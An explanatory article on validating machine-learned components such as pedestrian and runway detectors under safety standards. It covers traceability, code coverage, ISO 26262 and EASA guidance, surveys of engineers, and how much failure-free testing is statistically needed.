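# Validating machine-learned behaviour that cannot be traced to a design: sufficient data, hidden correlations and sudden changes in behaviour

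## What traceable design gives a tester, and what a learned model takes away

Validation, in safety engineering, means showing that a system is fit for its purpose and does not put people at unacceptable risk. Engineers who work on cars, aircraft, railway signals and medical devices share a way of checking software. They write down what the software must do, break that into a design, write code from the design, and test each layer against the document it came from. A machine-learning model takes its behaviour from examples instead of written instructions, so no design document explains why it treats two inputs differently. Engineers nevertheless use such models for perception in self-driving vehicles, for medical imaging and in avionics. Whoever has to approve one needs other evidence that serves the same purposes as the missing design.

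### The V-model and the trace

Engineers usually draw the process as a letter V. They work down the left arm from the general to the particular, write code at the bottom, and climb the right arm testing larger and larger assemblies. Each level on the left has a partner on the right. *Systems Engineering and ITS Project Development*, a text on traffic systems from the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), joins the two arms with four test plans, one per level. Here are those levels for a car that brakes by itself in an emergency, with invented figures:

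| Going down | In an emergency braking system | Matching check going up |
|---|---|---|
| Concept of operations | Drivers want fewer and milder collisions in town | Validation of the finished car in real traffic |
| System requirements | The car brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver has not taken over | System verification on a test track |
| High-level design | One unit reports objects, another decides, a third applies the brakes | Tests of each subsystem |
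| Detailed design | The deciding unit compares the time to collision with 1.2 seconds | Unit tests of that comparison |

The top row differs from the others because it concerns validation rather than testing. FHWA explains that testing compares the system with its requirements, while validation compares it with what its users needed. A car can therefore pass every test and still fail validation if a requirement was wrong. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the economic reason for this documentation, which is that errors found late cost far more to fix than errors found at the requirements stage.

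The V only works if someone keeps a record, called the trace, of which item belongs to which. NASA's rule on this, *SWE-052*, requires project managers to link software requirements upwards to the system requirements and hazards behind them, and downwards to design components, code and tests. The links must work in both directions. An engineer can start from a requirement and find the code that implements it and the test that checks it; an empty cell in the table of links means that something is missing. An engineer can also start from a piece of code and look for the requirement it serves. If there is none, NASA calls the code an "orphan", and the team has to decide whether it is necessary. If it is, they write the missing requirement.

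### Integrity levels and code coverage

How much of this a project must do depends on the harm a failure could cause, which standards express as an integrity level. The general industrial scale runs from safety integrity level (SIL) 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. The National Academies suggest traffic lights as an example of SIL 1 and fly-by-wire flight controls as an example of SIL 4. Cars have ASIL A to D, with D the strictest, and aircraft software has design assurance levels, with A the strictest.

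At the higher levels, passing all the tests is not enough, because the code may contain things that the tests never ran. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) explain how aviation deals with this in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*. Testers first write tests from the requirements, then run them and record which parts of the code ran, a step called structural coverage analysis. A tester who wrote tests from the code instead would tend to take the code's own output as the right answer, and could never discover a requirement that nobody had implemented.

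There are three main yardsticks. Statement coverage means that every executable statement ran at least once. Branch coverage (aviation people say "decision coverage") means that every decision in the program came out both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, goes inside the decision: the tests must show that each separate condition can change the outcome on its own. DO-178B, the aviation guidance that the tutorial explains, hands these out by level:

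| Software level | Requirements that tests must cover | Code coverage |
|---|---|---|
| A | High-level and low-level | Statement, decision and MC/DC |
| B | High-level and low-level | Statement and decision |
| C | High-level and low-level | Statement |
| D | High-level only | None |

*Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software* (2015) describes the same level A discipline under the successor document, with traceability analysis down to the compiled object code.

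Testing every combination of $n$ inputs to a decision takes $2^n$ tests. MC/DC is a compromise that can usually be met with $n+1$. In five avionics units from the mid-1990s, over 80% of the logical expressions had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. Testing every combination of 36 inputs would take about 69 billion tests, or nearly 22 years at a hundred tests a second, whereas MC/DC needs as few as 37 tests.

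Hayhurst and colleagues say that the statistical methods that work for physical parts do not carry over to software, and that nobody had found an objective test measure of software quality. The profession therefore relied on structure, counting lines of code rather than measuring how often the software fails. That becomes a problem once the structure is gone.

### A braking rule, from requirement to test

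NASA's *SWE-219*, which requires full MC/DC for all safety-critical code, illustrates the idea with a two-condition emergency brake. A version of it for the car above would start from this requirement: *the car shall apply the emergency brake when the time to collision is below 1.2 seconds and the driver is not overriding.* The programmer writes one line:

`if (timeToCollision < 1.2 && !driverOverride) applyEmergencyBrake();`

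A first test sets the time to collision at 0.8 seconds with no override, and the car brakes. This test alone gives full statement coverage, but it would also pass if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and". A second test, at 3.0 seconds with no override, should produce no braking. It catches that error and completes branch coverage, but both tests would still pass if the programmer had forgotten the override. A third test, at 0.8 seconds with the driver overriding, exposes that mistake, and the three tests together satisfy MC/DC.

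All three tests would still pass if the programmer had mistakenly written "less than or equal to". Only a test at exactly 1.2 seconds would reveal the mistake, and the tester knows to try that value because it appears in both the requirement and the line of code. The first benefit of the trace is therefore that the tester knows where behaviour changes. The tester also knows where it does not change, which saves more work. The line of code treats 0.5 and 0.6 seconds the same way, so one test can stand for the whole range.

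Suppose next that the coverage record shows a branch that no test ever entered. The tester inspects it and finds that it suppresses braking while the windscreen wipers are on, and that it was left over from debugging. No requirement mentions wipers, so the branch should not be there. Tracing allowed the tester to find it without anyone having to think of testing the brakes in the rain.

Finally, suppose the manufacturer raises the threshold to 1.4 seconds. The links lead from the requirement to one constant, a handful of boundary tests and the test-track runs. The engineers repeat those tests and runs. The steering test results remain valid, provided that nothing in the design connects steering to that constant.

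### A pedestrian detector through the same process

The rule needs a time to collision with *something*, so another part of the car has to report that a person is ahead. The requirement to *report every pedestrian within 40 metres in the car's path* is simple to state, but the detailed design is hard to write because it should explain how a pedestrian differs from a lamp post in terms of the numbers a camera produces. The National Academies observe that it is unclear how to specify even that an image contains a car.

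Developers therefore skip that level. They collect many thousands of street images, and people draw a labelled box around each pedestrian. These labelled examples are the training data. The model is normally a neural network, which consists of layers of simple arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up, and passes the result through a simple function to the next layer. A training program repeatedly compares the network's output with the labels and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The developers keep some of the images out of training and use this held-out data afterwards to measure how often the finished network is right.

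The tools used to test the braking rule work poorly on a neural network. The code that runs a network consists largely of loops of multiplication and addition, and processing any single photograph executes nearly all of it. A tester can therefore report almost complete statement coverage after one picture without learning whether the network recognises pedestrians. What the network learned is stored in its weights, and nobody wrote a requirement for any of them. The network also has no single threshold, like the braking rule's 1.2, that a tester could check on either side. Its boundary between "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian" runs through a space with as many dimensions as the image has pixel values.

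Developers can still write down the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which the system has to work, as parameters with ranges. The National Academies give the example of a driver-assistance system limited to freeways in daytime and good weather. For the pedestrian detector, the ODD might be city streets up to 50 km/h, any light from midday sun to street lamps, and rain but no snow. Testers can count which of these conditions they have covered, but the ODD doesn't list everything that can appear on those streets. The National Academies call such settings open worlds, where new kinds of object appear even inside the domain. The car must also detect whether it is still inside its ODD, and if it uses another learned component to look for fog, that component will make errors too.

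The images may also differ from what the car will meet, a problem known as distribution shift. The same chapter describes three ways this can happen. The training data may cover part of the ODD thinly. The developers may have used simulated scenes, because real near-misses are hard to collect, and simulation never looks quite like the street. Or the mix of cases may change. A learning method achieves a low average error by doing worse on rare cases, so its average error rises when those cases become common. The National Academies mention medical imaging systems that are trained on a university hospital's patients and then used in a hospital that serves veterans or rural districts. Held-out data reveals little of this, since it comes from the same collection as the training data and has the same gaps.

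### Koopman and Wagner's argument

In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) identified five areas where the V model is hard to apply to autonomous vehicles. They used the version of the V in ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, which ties each type of testing to a design or requirement document. One of the five areas was inductive learning, which derives general rules from particular examples.

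They asked what could fill each position on the V if one still drew it for a learned model. On the left, the training set replaces the requirements, because it is the only full statement of what the system should do, and the rules the network has learned replace the design. On the right, held-out data replaces the tests. They then explain why this mapping fails.

Reviewers can read a requirements document and notice an omission, but Koopman and Wagner ask how anyone would know that a training set is "complete". They warn that if the set lacks a moderately rare case, the system might not behave as its developers expect. For example, if a pedestrian detector's training images contain few or no people in wheelchairs, the detector might come to associate "pedestrian" with walking on two legs, even though nobody decided that it should. If the held-out images came from the same streets, they contain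 few wheelchairs too, so the detector's score stays high.

A hand-written detector might have had the same fault. Hayhurst and colleagues admit that requirements are often incomplete, and coverage analysis cannot supply a requirement that nobody thought of. But a hand-written specification would have had to say "two legs" somewhere that a colleague could read and object to, and the trained detector has no such written statement to review.

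Legibility is their word for whether people can understand how a learned system works. A network's result is a weighted combination of features, and the weighting is often inscrutable or at least unintuitive. Reviewers therefore can't compare the network with the requirements, as they would a design in the middle of the V, so validation has to rely mostly on large amounts of testing.

Testing then faces the black swan problem. Someone who has seen thousands of white swans may conclude that all swans are white, and seeing more white swans won't correct the mistake. Similarly, thousands of uneventful test miles show only that a car can handle uneventful miles. Koopman and Wagner therefore argue that some testing should try to refute the belief that the system is correct, by deliberately feeding it strange and faulty inputs.

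Suppose the developers learn about the wheelchairs and try to fix the detector by adding a few hundred images and retraining it. With the braking rule, the trace showed which tests to repeat. With the detector, according to Koopman and Wagner, even a small change to the training data might produce a radically different set of learned rules, so the developers must validate the whole detector again with fresh data.

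These claims have different kinds of support. Training data stands in for a specification almost by definition. The National Academies said much the same nine years later, noting that each learning component has a set of training examples where other components have a written functional specification. The claim about small data changes concerns how networks behave, and Koopman and Wagner supported it with engineering judgement, not measurements. In their slides, they gave the chance of brittle results as "unknown (significant?)". The wheelchair case above is an illustration, not a finding about a real detector. Even if nobody may *assume* that old test results still hold after retraining, it does not follow that they usually don't.

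Koopman's position has, if anything, hardened. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026), a paper on software assurance, reports his later view that machine learning breaks the V-model because it is probabilistic rather than rigorous. James (2026), in *Testing alone is not enough to improve embodied AI safety*, quotes him telling a trade magazine that June of "a big misunderstanding that testing gets you safety". A trained detector with fixed weights will normally give the same answer to the same image every time, so "probabilistic" better describes the evidence about the detector. That evidence is statistical because the intermediate levels of the V-model, which would have supported a different kind of argument, are missing. Koopman's 2016 diagnosis seems more precise than his later one.

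Others would repair the V-model instead. The National Academies propose that engineers divide the operating domain into scenarios, such as turning right across a crossing or merging onto an expressway, specify how much training data each scenario needs and how that data must vary, and measure the error rate for each scenario. A separate team would write its own data requirements and collect its own test data. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) similarly proposes written, testable requirements for the sources, freshness and quality of data. This restores much of the traceability, since an engineer could follow a link from "crossing at night" to a set of images and then to an error rate. However, the link does not include the rules the model learned, so it cannot explain why the error rate is what it is, or whether it would hold on a different set of night-time crossings.

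### Three questions in place of the trace

If training data takes the place of requirements, a gap in the data is a missing requirement, but it doesn't show up as an empty cell in a traceability table. A tester therefore first has to establish whether there was enough data. Quantity alone doesn't settle this, since data from a million sunny afternoons contains no fog. A manufacturer also can't simply drive until the rare failures appear. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Wagner, 2017) gives an aviation yardstick of about a billion operating hours per catastrophic event from the failure of any one function.

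The tester also loses the orphan search. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to be using snow in the background as critical evidence for a bear. Like the wiper branch, this is behaviour that no requirement called for. In hand-written code it would have its own lines, which a coverage record would show, but in the network it has none. Snow was a hidden correlation, a feature that predicts the right answer in the collected data for reasons unrelated to the task. A model that relies on one is using a shortcut. If the held-out pictures also show bears in snow, the shortcut improves the test score, so an assessor cannot use accuracy alone to determine whether the model relies on the right features.

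A learned model's behaviour can also change suddenly. One test at 0.8 seconds could stand for its neighbours because anyone could read the comparison. According to the National Academies, the safety of a learned component depends instead on assuming a form of smoothness, so that an input between two training examples gets a response between their labels. Koopman and Wagner had already shown why that is a lot to assume. Their slides reproduce pictures from Christian Szegedy and colleagues in which a network recognises a bus, then fails to recognise it after a change so slight that the slide has to magnify the difference. They warn that inputs that look almost the same to a person need not be almost the same to the model. The US Department of Defense's *TE of AIES Guidebook* (2025), written for people who test AI-enabled military systems, lists two obstacles to generalising from particular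 tests: sensitivity to small input changes and the complex dependence of a model's output on its training data. Because of that dependence, behaviour can also jump when the training data changes. Adding a few hundred pictures of wheelchair users may fix a detector's failure to recognise them, but the developer cannot know whether it still detects cyclists without running the tests again.

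## Reviews of the safety standards, surveys of engineers, and the rules written since

Koopman and Wagner argued that a learned model fits badly into the V model of development. An assessor applying a particular standard needs to know which clauses a developer can still follow and which no longer refer to anything in the product. A year after their paper, three researchers at the University of Waterloo went through the car industry's safety standard to find out.

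### Counting what survives in ISO 26262

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, examined Part 6 of the standard, which covers software. It lists 75 techniques and marks each one, for each ASIL, as highly recommended, recommended or neither. Of these, 34 apply to single software units and the other 41 to the architecture that connects them. Salay and colleagues assumed that a car maker would use learning only inside units and write ordinary code for the rest, so they concentrated on the 34. They sorted them into three classes:

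| Class | What it means for a learned component | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Directly applicable | The developer can use the technique unchanged | Boundary-value analysis, error guessing, fault injection |
| Adaptable | The technique needs modification | Walk-through of the design by reviewers |
| Not applicable | The technique concerns source code and has no counterpart in a model | Ban on using one variable name for several purposes |

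About 40% of the unit-level techniques, or roughly fourteen, were in the last class. The share was much the same among the recommended techniques alone.

Most of these failures arise because the standard was written with languages like C in mind. Its rules cover pointers, jumps and variable names, none of which a trained network has. Salay and colleagues add that the same bias makes it hard to accept functional and logic programming, which are mature ways of writing software, so part of the 40% reflects narrow drafting rather than danger. They suggest that the standard should state the purpose of each technique. The ban on reusing variable names, for instance, is meant to keep reviewers from getting confused and missing a bug. A reworded clause could ask for any accepted technique that makes an implementation clearer. That change would be sensible if machine learning had such techniques,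 but a year later two of the same researchers still listed the lack of accepted design principles as a gap.

Techniques classed as "directly applicable" also need some caution. A tester can apply boundary-value analysis to the pedestrian detector by placing a person at 39, 40 and 41 metres. But the detector, unlike the braking rule, need not change its behaviour at the limit stated in the requirement. It may do so at 31 metres on a wet evening, and the tester has nothing to indicate that distance, so the analysis can miss the change.

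Most of the highly recommended techniques that still apply to machine learning are for the lower ASILs, so developers lose more help on the functions that could do the most harm.

Salay and colleagues also advised against end-to-end learning, in which one network turns camera images straight into steering commands, because such a system has no separate units to review. Their view of retraining was slightly less strict than Koopman and Wagner's. Two training runs, even on identical data, may produce networks with very different weights, but the networks may still behave alike. Either way, the developer cannot rely on the old assessment of the weights and needs new tests to check whether the behaviour is the same.

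### What a missing specification costs, and what an unreadable model costs

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, extended the review to every process requirement in Part 6. This time they separated two obstacles. A learned component usually has no complete specification, and people usually cannot interpret the finished model. They asked how much of the standard's verification (checking a design or implementation by review and analysis) and how much of its testing would survive each obstacle on its own. For an integrity level $a$, they calculated

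$$S(a)=\frac{\sum_{m} C(m)\,R(m,a)}{\sum_{m} R(m,a)}$$

where $m$ runs over the methods, $C(m)$ is 1 if the developer can still use the method and 0 otherwise, and $R(m,a)$ is 1 for a recommended method and 2 for a highly recommended one. A score of 1 would mean that nothing is lost. Averaged over the four ASILs, the scores were:

| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but an interpretable model | 0.50 | 0.52 |
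| A specification, but no interpretable model | 0.26 | 0.97 |

Testing is hardly affected when nobody can read the model, because a tester only needs to know the right answer. But verification loses three quarters of its weight, because reviewers have nothing to inspect.

The pedestrian detector has both problems at once, while each row covers only one. A method has to work despite both problems to be usable on the detector, so the detector's scores can be at most the lower figure in each column, which is 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing. These figures rest on the two researchers' judgement of what each method needs, and they count methods, not the faults each method would catch. As a rough measure of the loss, they still support Koopman and Wagner's view that an assessor of a learned model has to rely on testing.

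### Partial specifications

Salay and Czarnecki propose writing down whatever part of the missing specification one can. Unlike a complete specification, which fixes the output for every input, a partial one only rules out some outputs, but it does so for an unlimited number of inputs, which no training set can do.

One kind uses necessary and sufficient conditions. A standing figure with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head is almost certainly a pedestrian, so the description is a sufficient condition. It isn't a necessary one because, as Salay and Czarnecki point out, a pedestrian may be in a wheelchair. Being less than eight feet tall is a necessary condition, so a simple check can reject a detector's report of a twelve-foot pedestrian.

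The other kind is an invariant, a change to the input that should leave the output alone. If $F$ is the detector and $g$ is the change, the requirement is

$$F(g(I)) = F(I)\quad\text{for every image } I.$$

Here $g$ might shift the picture one pixel to the right or add snow. This is the closest thing in the ISO 26262 reviews to a written requirement against sudden changes in behaviour, because the detector must still detect a pedestrian after a one-pixel shift.

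Both kinds have a weakness that Salay and Czarnecki call the grounding problem. "Leg" is no easier to define in pixels than "pedestrian", so a condition about legs needs another component, probably a learned one, to check it. Invariants have the same problem once they go beyond simple geometry. Shifting an image takes one line of code, but for adding snow Salay and Czarnecki point to a generative network, a model that produces images. A tester who uses it then has to check whether the snow looks realistic.

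### Twelve new requirements

Salay and Czarnecki amended several existing clauses of Part 6 so that they cover data as well as code, and wrote twelve new requirements. Grouped by stage, these are:

| Stage | What the developer would have to do |
|---|---|
| Decision to use learning | Show that ordinary programming could not acceptably do the job |
| Data | Collect a data set, verify it against written data requirements, and quantify its uncertainty |
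| Choice of model | Pick the most interpretable type of model that can do the job, preferably one with the partial specification built in |
| Features | Show that every feature the model uses is causally related to its output |
| Training | Examine the training procedure for mismatches with the operating environment and for overfitting (learning details peculiar to the training examples), and train the partial specification into the model where possible |
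| Testing | State how the data will be divided, validate how well the model generalises, and establish *why* each test passed or failed |

The requirement about the decision to use learning is the most practical. A car needs a learned component to detect every pedestrian within ten metres, because nobody can fully state what a pedestrian looks like, but engineers can program it to detect every obstacle in that range with radar or laser ranging. If the car only has to avoid hitting things, obstacle detection is enough, and the developer can keep the learned component out of the safety argument.

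The requirements on features and on the reasons for test results directly address hidden correlations. Under the ordinary rules, a classifier that recognises a bear by the snow behind it passes the test on that photograph. Salay and Czarnecki would count passing for the wrong reason as unintended functionality.

Salay and Czarnecki suggest that developers comply by using LIME, a program that estimates how much each part of an input contributed to one prediction, and then having an expert judge whether the important parts are relevant to the task. An expert who saw the snow highlighted would presumably object. But LIME deals with one prediction at a time, while the requirement covers all the features the model uses, and a deep network forms its features during training without producing a list of them. The requirement is for the right evidence, but in 2018 nobody had a general way to supply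 it. Salay and Czarnecki acknowledge this, describing the content of many of their requirements as the subject of active research.

### What engineers thought in 2017

A Swedish project, whose partners included Volvo Cars and the truck maker AB Volvo, sought the views of people who have to follow the standard. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) combined a review of 64 papers with six workshops and a questionnaire.

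The workshops raised good questions but answered few of them. Participants asked whether footage from a car's camera could train a truck's network, even though the truck's camera sits much higher, or whether a truck maker should collect its own footage. They also asked what complete test coverage means for a network, and whether they could treat a wrong classification as a hardware failure, for which ISO 26262 sets target rates.

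The questionnaire ran online in July and August 2017 and received 49 responses. Twenty respondents worked mainly on cars and 14 in aerospace, and 38 of the 49 worked mainly in Europe. They said how far they agreed with three general statements, then rated how important seven challenges were and how promising five kinds of solution were. Twenty-nine agreed that their organisations regarded the verification and validation of learned features as particularly difficult, and only ten thought their organisations were well prepared for it.

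Respondents rated robustness the most important challenge, with 29 of the 42 who rated it calling it extremely important. Among the solutions, they thought simulated test cases the most promising and probabilistic methods the least, with process guidelines next to last. The researchers' literature review had found that academics worked mostly on formal methods, control theory and probabilistic methods, so engineers and academics largely agreed about the problems but disagreed about how to solve them.

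These numbers support only tentative conclusions. Borg and colleagues recruited respondents through their project's extended network and LinkedIn groups on safety-critical development, so the respondents were people with an interest in the subject. The response rate is unknown. None of the respondents considered themselves an expert in machine learning, and eight reported no knowledge of it. Between seven and thirteen people left each rating blank or answered "I don't know".

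The meaning of the winning category, robustness, is also unclear. The researchers defined it as correct functioning under invalid inputs or stressful conditions, but people in the workshops often used it to mean "something you can trust", and the researchers called for a study of what industry means by the word. The list of challenges had no separate entry for gaps in the training data or for hidden correlations, so the survey cannot show how engineers would have ranked two of the problems that matter most here. The group surveyed, mostly European engineers in 2017, found the task hard, felt unready, and expected more from simulation than from new procedures.

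Workshop participants also liked the idea of a safety cage, a separate component that monitors the network's inputs and switches control to conventional software when an input looks unlike the training data. The National Academies have since explained why such a component will also make mistakes. To recognise something as new, the system has to represent it differently from familiar things, but a network learns to represent only what its training task required. The component may therefore miss an object that is new in some other respect.

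Borg and colleagues concluded that the gap was too wide to close with amendments and that the industry needed new standards. Salay and Czarnecki had kept the structure of the old standard and added clauses. Aviation, which had worked on neural networks for flight control a decade before car makers took up deep learning, eventually combined new standards with additions to old ones.

### Aviation's review and its draft standard

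In aviation, a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE compared the existing standards for aircraft systems, software and hardware with the way developers build learned models. It published the gaps it found in 2021 as AIR6988 (ER-022 in EUROCAE's numbering).

The same committee then began work on a process standard, ARP6983 / ED-324. Its draft covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. The restriction to frozen models makes sense, because evidence about a model would no longer apply once the model changed. The draft also goes no higher than design assurance level C, which excludes the levels at which aviation relies most heavily on the structure of code.

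### EASA's W-shaped process

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), a regulator that would have to approve applications, issued its first guidance in 2021. Aviation Today (2021) reported that the agency saw the main challenge as guaranteeing that a model trained on a sample of data will perform adequately on operational data outside that sample. EASA called its answer "learning assurance" and drew it as a W-shaped diagram.

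The fullest description that EASA has finalised is in EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, from March 2024. Level 1 systems help a person to take in information or decide. Level 2 systems act automatically, under human oversight. Suppose a company wants approval for a camera system that locates the runway during landing and shows it to the pilots. Its path through the W would look like this:

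1. *Planning.* The company describes every step it intends to take and how those steps connect with the ordinary development process for the rest of the aircraft.
2. *Requirements.* It writes down what the learned component has to do, including its safety, security, operational and interface requirements. The component must also come with ways to monitor whether it is inside its ODD, detect inputs unlike the training data, and record data in service.
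3. *Operating conditions.* It defines the parameters of the ODD, such as runway width, angle of approach, height of the sun and visibility, and traces each one to the operating conditions of the whole system where a counterpart exists.
4. *Data.* It collects and labels images and checks whether they are complete and representative with respect to those parameters.
5. *Learning.* It chooses a type of network and a training method, trains the model, and verifies the result. This is the peak in the middle of the W.
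6. *Implementation.* It converts the trained model into a form that runs on the aircraft's computer. Conversion can alter the outputs, for example through rounding, which is why the diagram goes down a second time.
7. *Verification.* It verifies the converted model, integrates it with the other components, checks the data and the learning again independently, and finally returns to the requirements.

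The company follows the established rules above the dotted line in EASA's diagram and the rules for learning below it. The traditional V continues alongside the W for every component without machine learning. EASA expects developers to return to earlier steps in the list repeatedly. If the model fails on low winter sun, for example, the company goes back to the data.

This restores much of the trace. An assessor could start from "sun five degrees above the horizon" and find the requirement that mentions it, the images that represent it and the tests that used them. But the trace still breaks off between the data and the behaviour, as it does in the National Academies' version of the V. EASA has separate objectives on explainability, and how far they can fill this gap depends on the methods for looking inside a model. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) concedes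 that developers may find it difficult to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by passing requirements down from level to level.

### From guidance to rules

A concept paper is non-binding guidance. To turn it into rules, EASA published a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to the agency's terms of reference, the rulemaking builds on the 2024 guidance. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* gives the scope as supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2. It reports a three-month comment period and a second proposal, planned for 2026, to apply the generic rules to particular areas of aviation.

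On 3 June 2026 the agency also proposed a third issue of the concept paper. The proposal would extend the paper to symbolic AI, Level 3 systems that may run without a person present, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards (EASA, 2026). Comments closed on 12 August. In its paper for the September conference, EASA still described the amendment and the third issue as proposals.

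The proposed amendment responds to Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU's AI Act. Article 10, in that section, requires the training, validation and test data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations apply in phases. It affects aircraft indirectly, by amending the EU's basic aviation regulation.

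Article 10 comes close to requiring by law that there be enough data, the tester's first question, but it sets no number for "sufficiently". A runway system's images, for example, might be representative of summer at large airports and of little else. Assessors need something more specific to check, and EASA funded a two-year research project, MLEAP, partly to find methods for judging whether data is complete and representative.

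In December 2024, ISO published PAS 8800, which covers artificial intelligence and safety in road vehicles. It supplements ISO 26262 and is a publicly available specification, a step below a full international standard. The United Nations regulation on automated driving systems relies more on a safety case, which the manufacturer prepares and an authority examines.

### What a completed process proves

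Suppose the runway company has done everything on the list: it has defined the parameters, collected images across their ranges, kept the test data separate and measured the results. Its files record this work, but not how the model finds a runway. If nearly every image in the collection has approach lights in front of the runway, the model may have learned to detect the lights instead of the runway, and it will still pass every test on images from the same collection.

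A data requirement that included runways without lights would prevent this, but only if someone thought of lights when writing it. The W has no equivalent of the coverage record that revealed the wiper branch. Salay and Czarnecki's requirement to give a reason for every test result would serve the same purpose, if developers could meet it.

Defenders of process evidence can fairly reply that conventional standards argue from process too. Salay and Czarnecki explain that ISO 26262 rests on the principle that developers who work with adequate rigour reduce the remaining risk from software failure to an acceptable level. Like the aviation guidance that Hayhurst and colleagues explained, the standard concentrates on that rigour and does not explicitly measure error rates. Dismissing the W because it only documents diligence would therefore mean dismissing the certification of most flight software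 as well.

The reply refutes the claim that process evidence is worthless, but it doesn't make the two processes equal. Rigour in ordinary software comes largely from people reading the design against the requirements and the code against the design, and finding mistakes that no test would have triggered. By Salay and Czarnecki's count, three quarters of that activity is lost when nobody can interpret the model, and a developer as conscientious as anyone in aviation may still be unable to replace it.

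Under ISO 26262, every failed software test is serious at every ASIL, because programmers can remove any error they have found. A detector that is right on 99% of 10,000 held-out images has failed 100 tests. Its developers can't fix those failures one at a time, because retraining changes the whole model, and the next version will fail on some images too. The argument from rigour works best when the remaining faults are few and unknown, but these developers already know of 100 failures.

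Engineers in the Swedish workshops wanted to know whether they could count wrong classifications as hardware failures, since standards accept a small rate of random hardware failure that nobody can eliminate. But a worn component fails at random in one car, while a detector with fixed weights that misses a pedestrian in one image will miss that pedestrian every time it receives the same image, in every car that uses it. Its failure rate on the road will resemble the rate in testing only if the mix of situations is the same, and nobody controls that mix on the road.

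Anyone with enough labelled data can estimate a learned model's error rate, which is rarely possible with conventional software. EASA makes use of this in the questions it suggests authorities ask applicants, one of which is how they verified the model's performance, generalisation and robustness. To answer, a company needs a measured error rate, rather than a list of the steps it followed, and an argument for how far that rate will hold on runways that are new to the model.

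## Statistical theory: how much testing would be enough

The amount of testing a company needs to measure an error rate depends mostly on how low the rate has to be. Testers will find out within an afternoon if a detector misses one pedestrian in a hundred. They may never see a failure in a braking system that fails once in a billion hours, but they may also never see one in a system that fails once in a million hours.

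### What a run without failures proves

Suppose testers run a system $n$ times and see no failure. If every trial fails independently with the same unknown probability $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The testers can then reject every value of $p$ that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest value they cannot reject satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

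By the rule of three, if a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. The limit is about 1% after 300 clean trials and about 0.1% after 3,000. Here, "95% confidence" means that a system with a failure rate above the limit would pass such a test at most one time in twenty, not that the system has a 95% chance of being good enough.

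The same formula works for hours of operation. Showing that a system meets Koopman and Wagner's yardstick of one catastrophic failure per billion hours requires about 3 billion failure-free hours. A million cars that each drive an hour a day would need 3,000 days, or a little over eight years. If one catastrophic failure occurs during testing, the total rises to about 4.7 billion hours.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), did this calculation for the RAND Corporation in miles. They used the record of American drivers in 2013, which was 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. They asked how far self-driving cars would have to go to support three different claims with 95% confidence:

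| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one (no failures in the test) | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The measured rate is within 20% of the true one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% better than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The top row again follows from the rule of three, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. The bottom row also assumes 80% power, meaning that if a fleet really is 20% better, the test has an 80% chance of showing it. At 5 billion miles, that chance would be only 50%. If the cars were 5% better, the required distance would be 215 billion miles.

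Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, objects that RAND, Mobileye and Volvo all used the Gaussian distribution for such estimates, although it fits low crash counts poorly. The objection does not apply to the top row, which needs no such approximation. Kalra and Paddock limit the approximation to cases with more than 30 expected failures, and about 99 deaths would be expected over their 11 billion miles.

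The table also shows that testers can learn a good deal about ordinary crashes. Even 275 million miles no longer looks unrealistic. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, although its system changed over the years it took to accumulate them.

### Ultra-high reliability

Engineers had the same problem with ordinary software long before they put learned models in cars. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a requirement that the chance of failure during a ten-hour flight be at most one in a billion. A system that just meets it fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Testers would expect to wait about 1.1 million years to see a single failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000.

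They then examined ways a developer might hope to shorten the wait. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an experiment they cite, removing successive bugs cut a program's failure probability from 0.98 per input to less than 0.001. Even if that trend continued perfectly, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

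Tests can also be run faster than real time. This works for systems that act rarely, such as one that handles a single input a day. A flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second, so it has far more chances to fail in ten hours. Butler and Finelli add that somebody also has to determine whether each answer was right. For a pedestrian detector, this is the expensive part, because people have to label the images, whereas a computer can replay them unattended.

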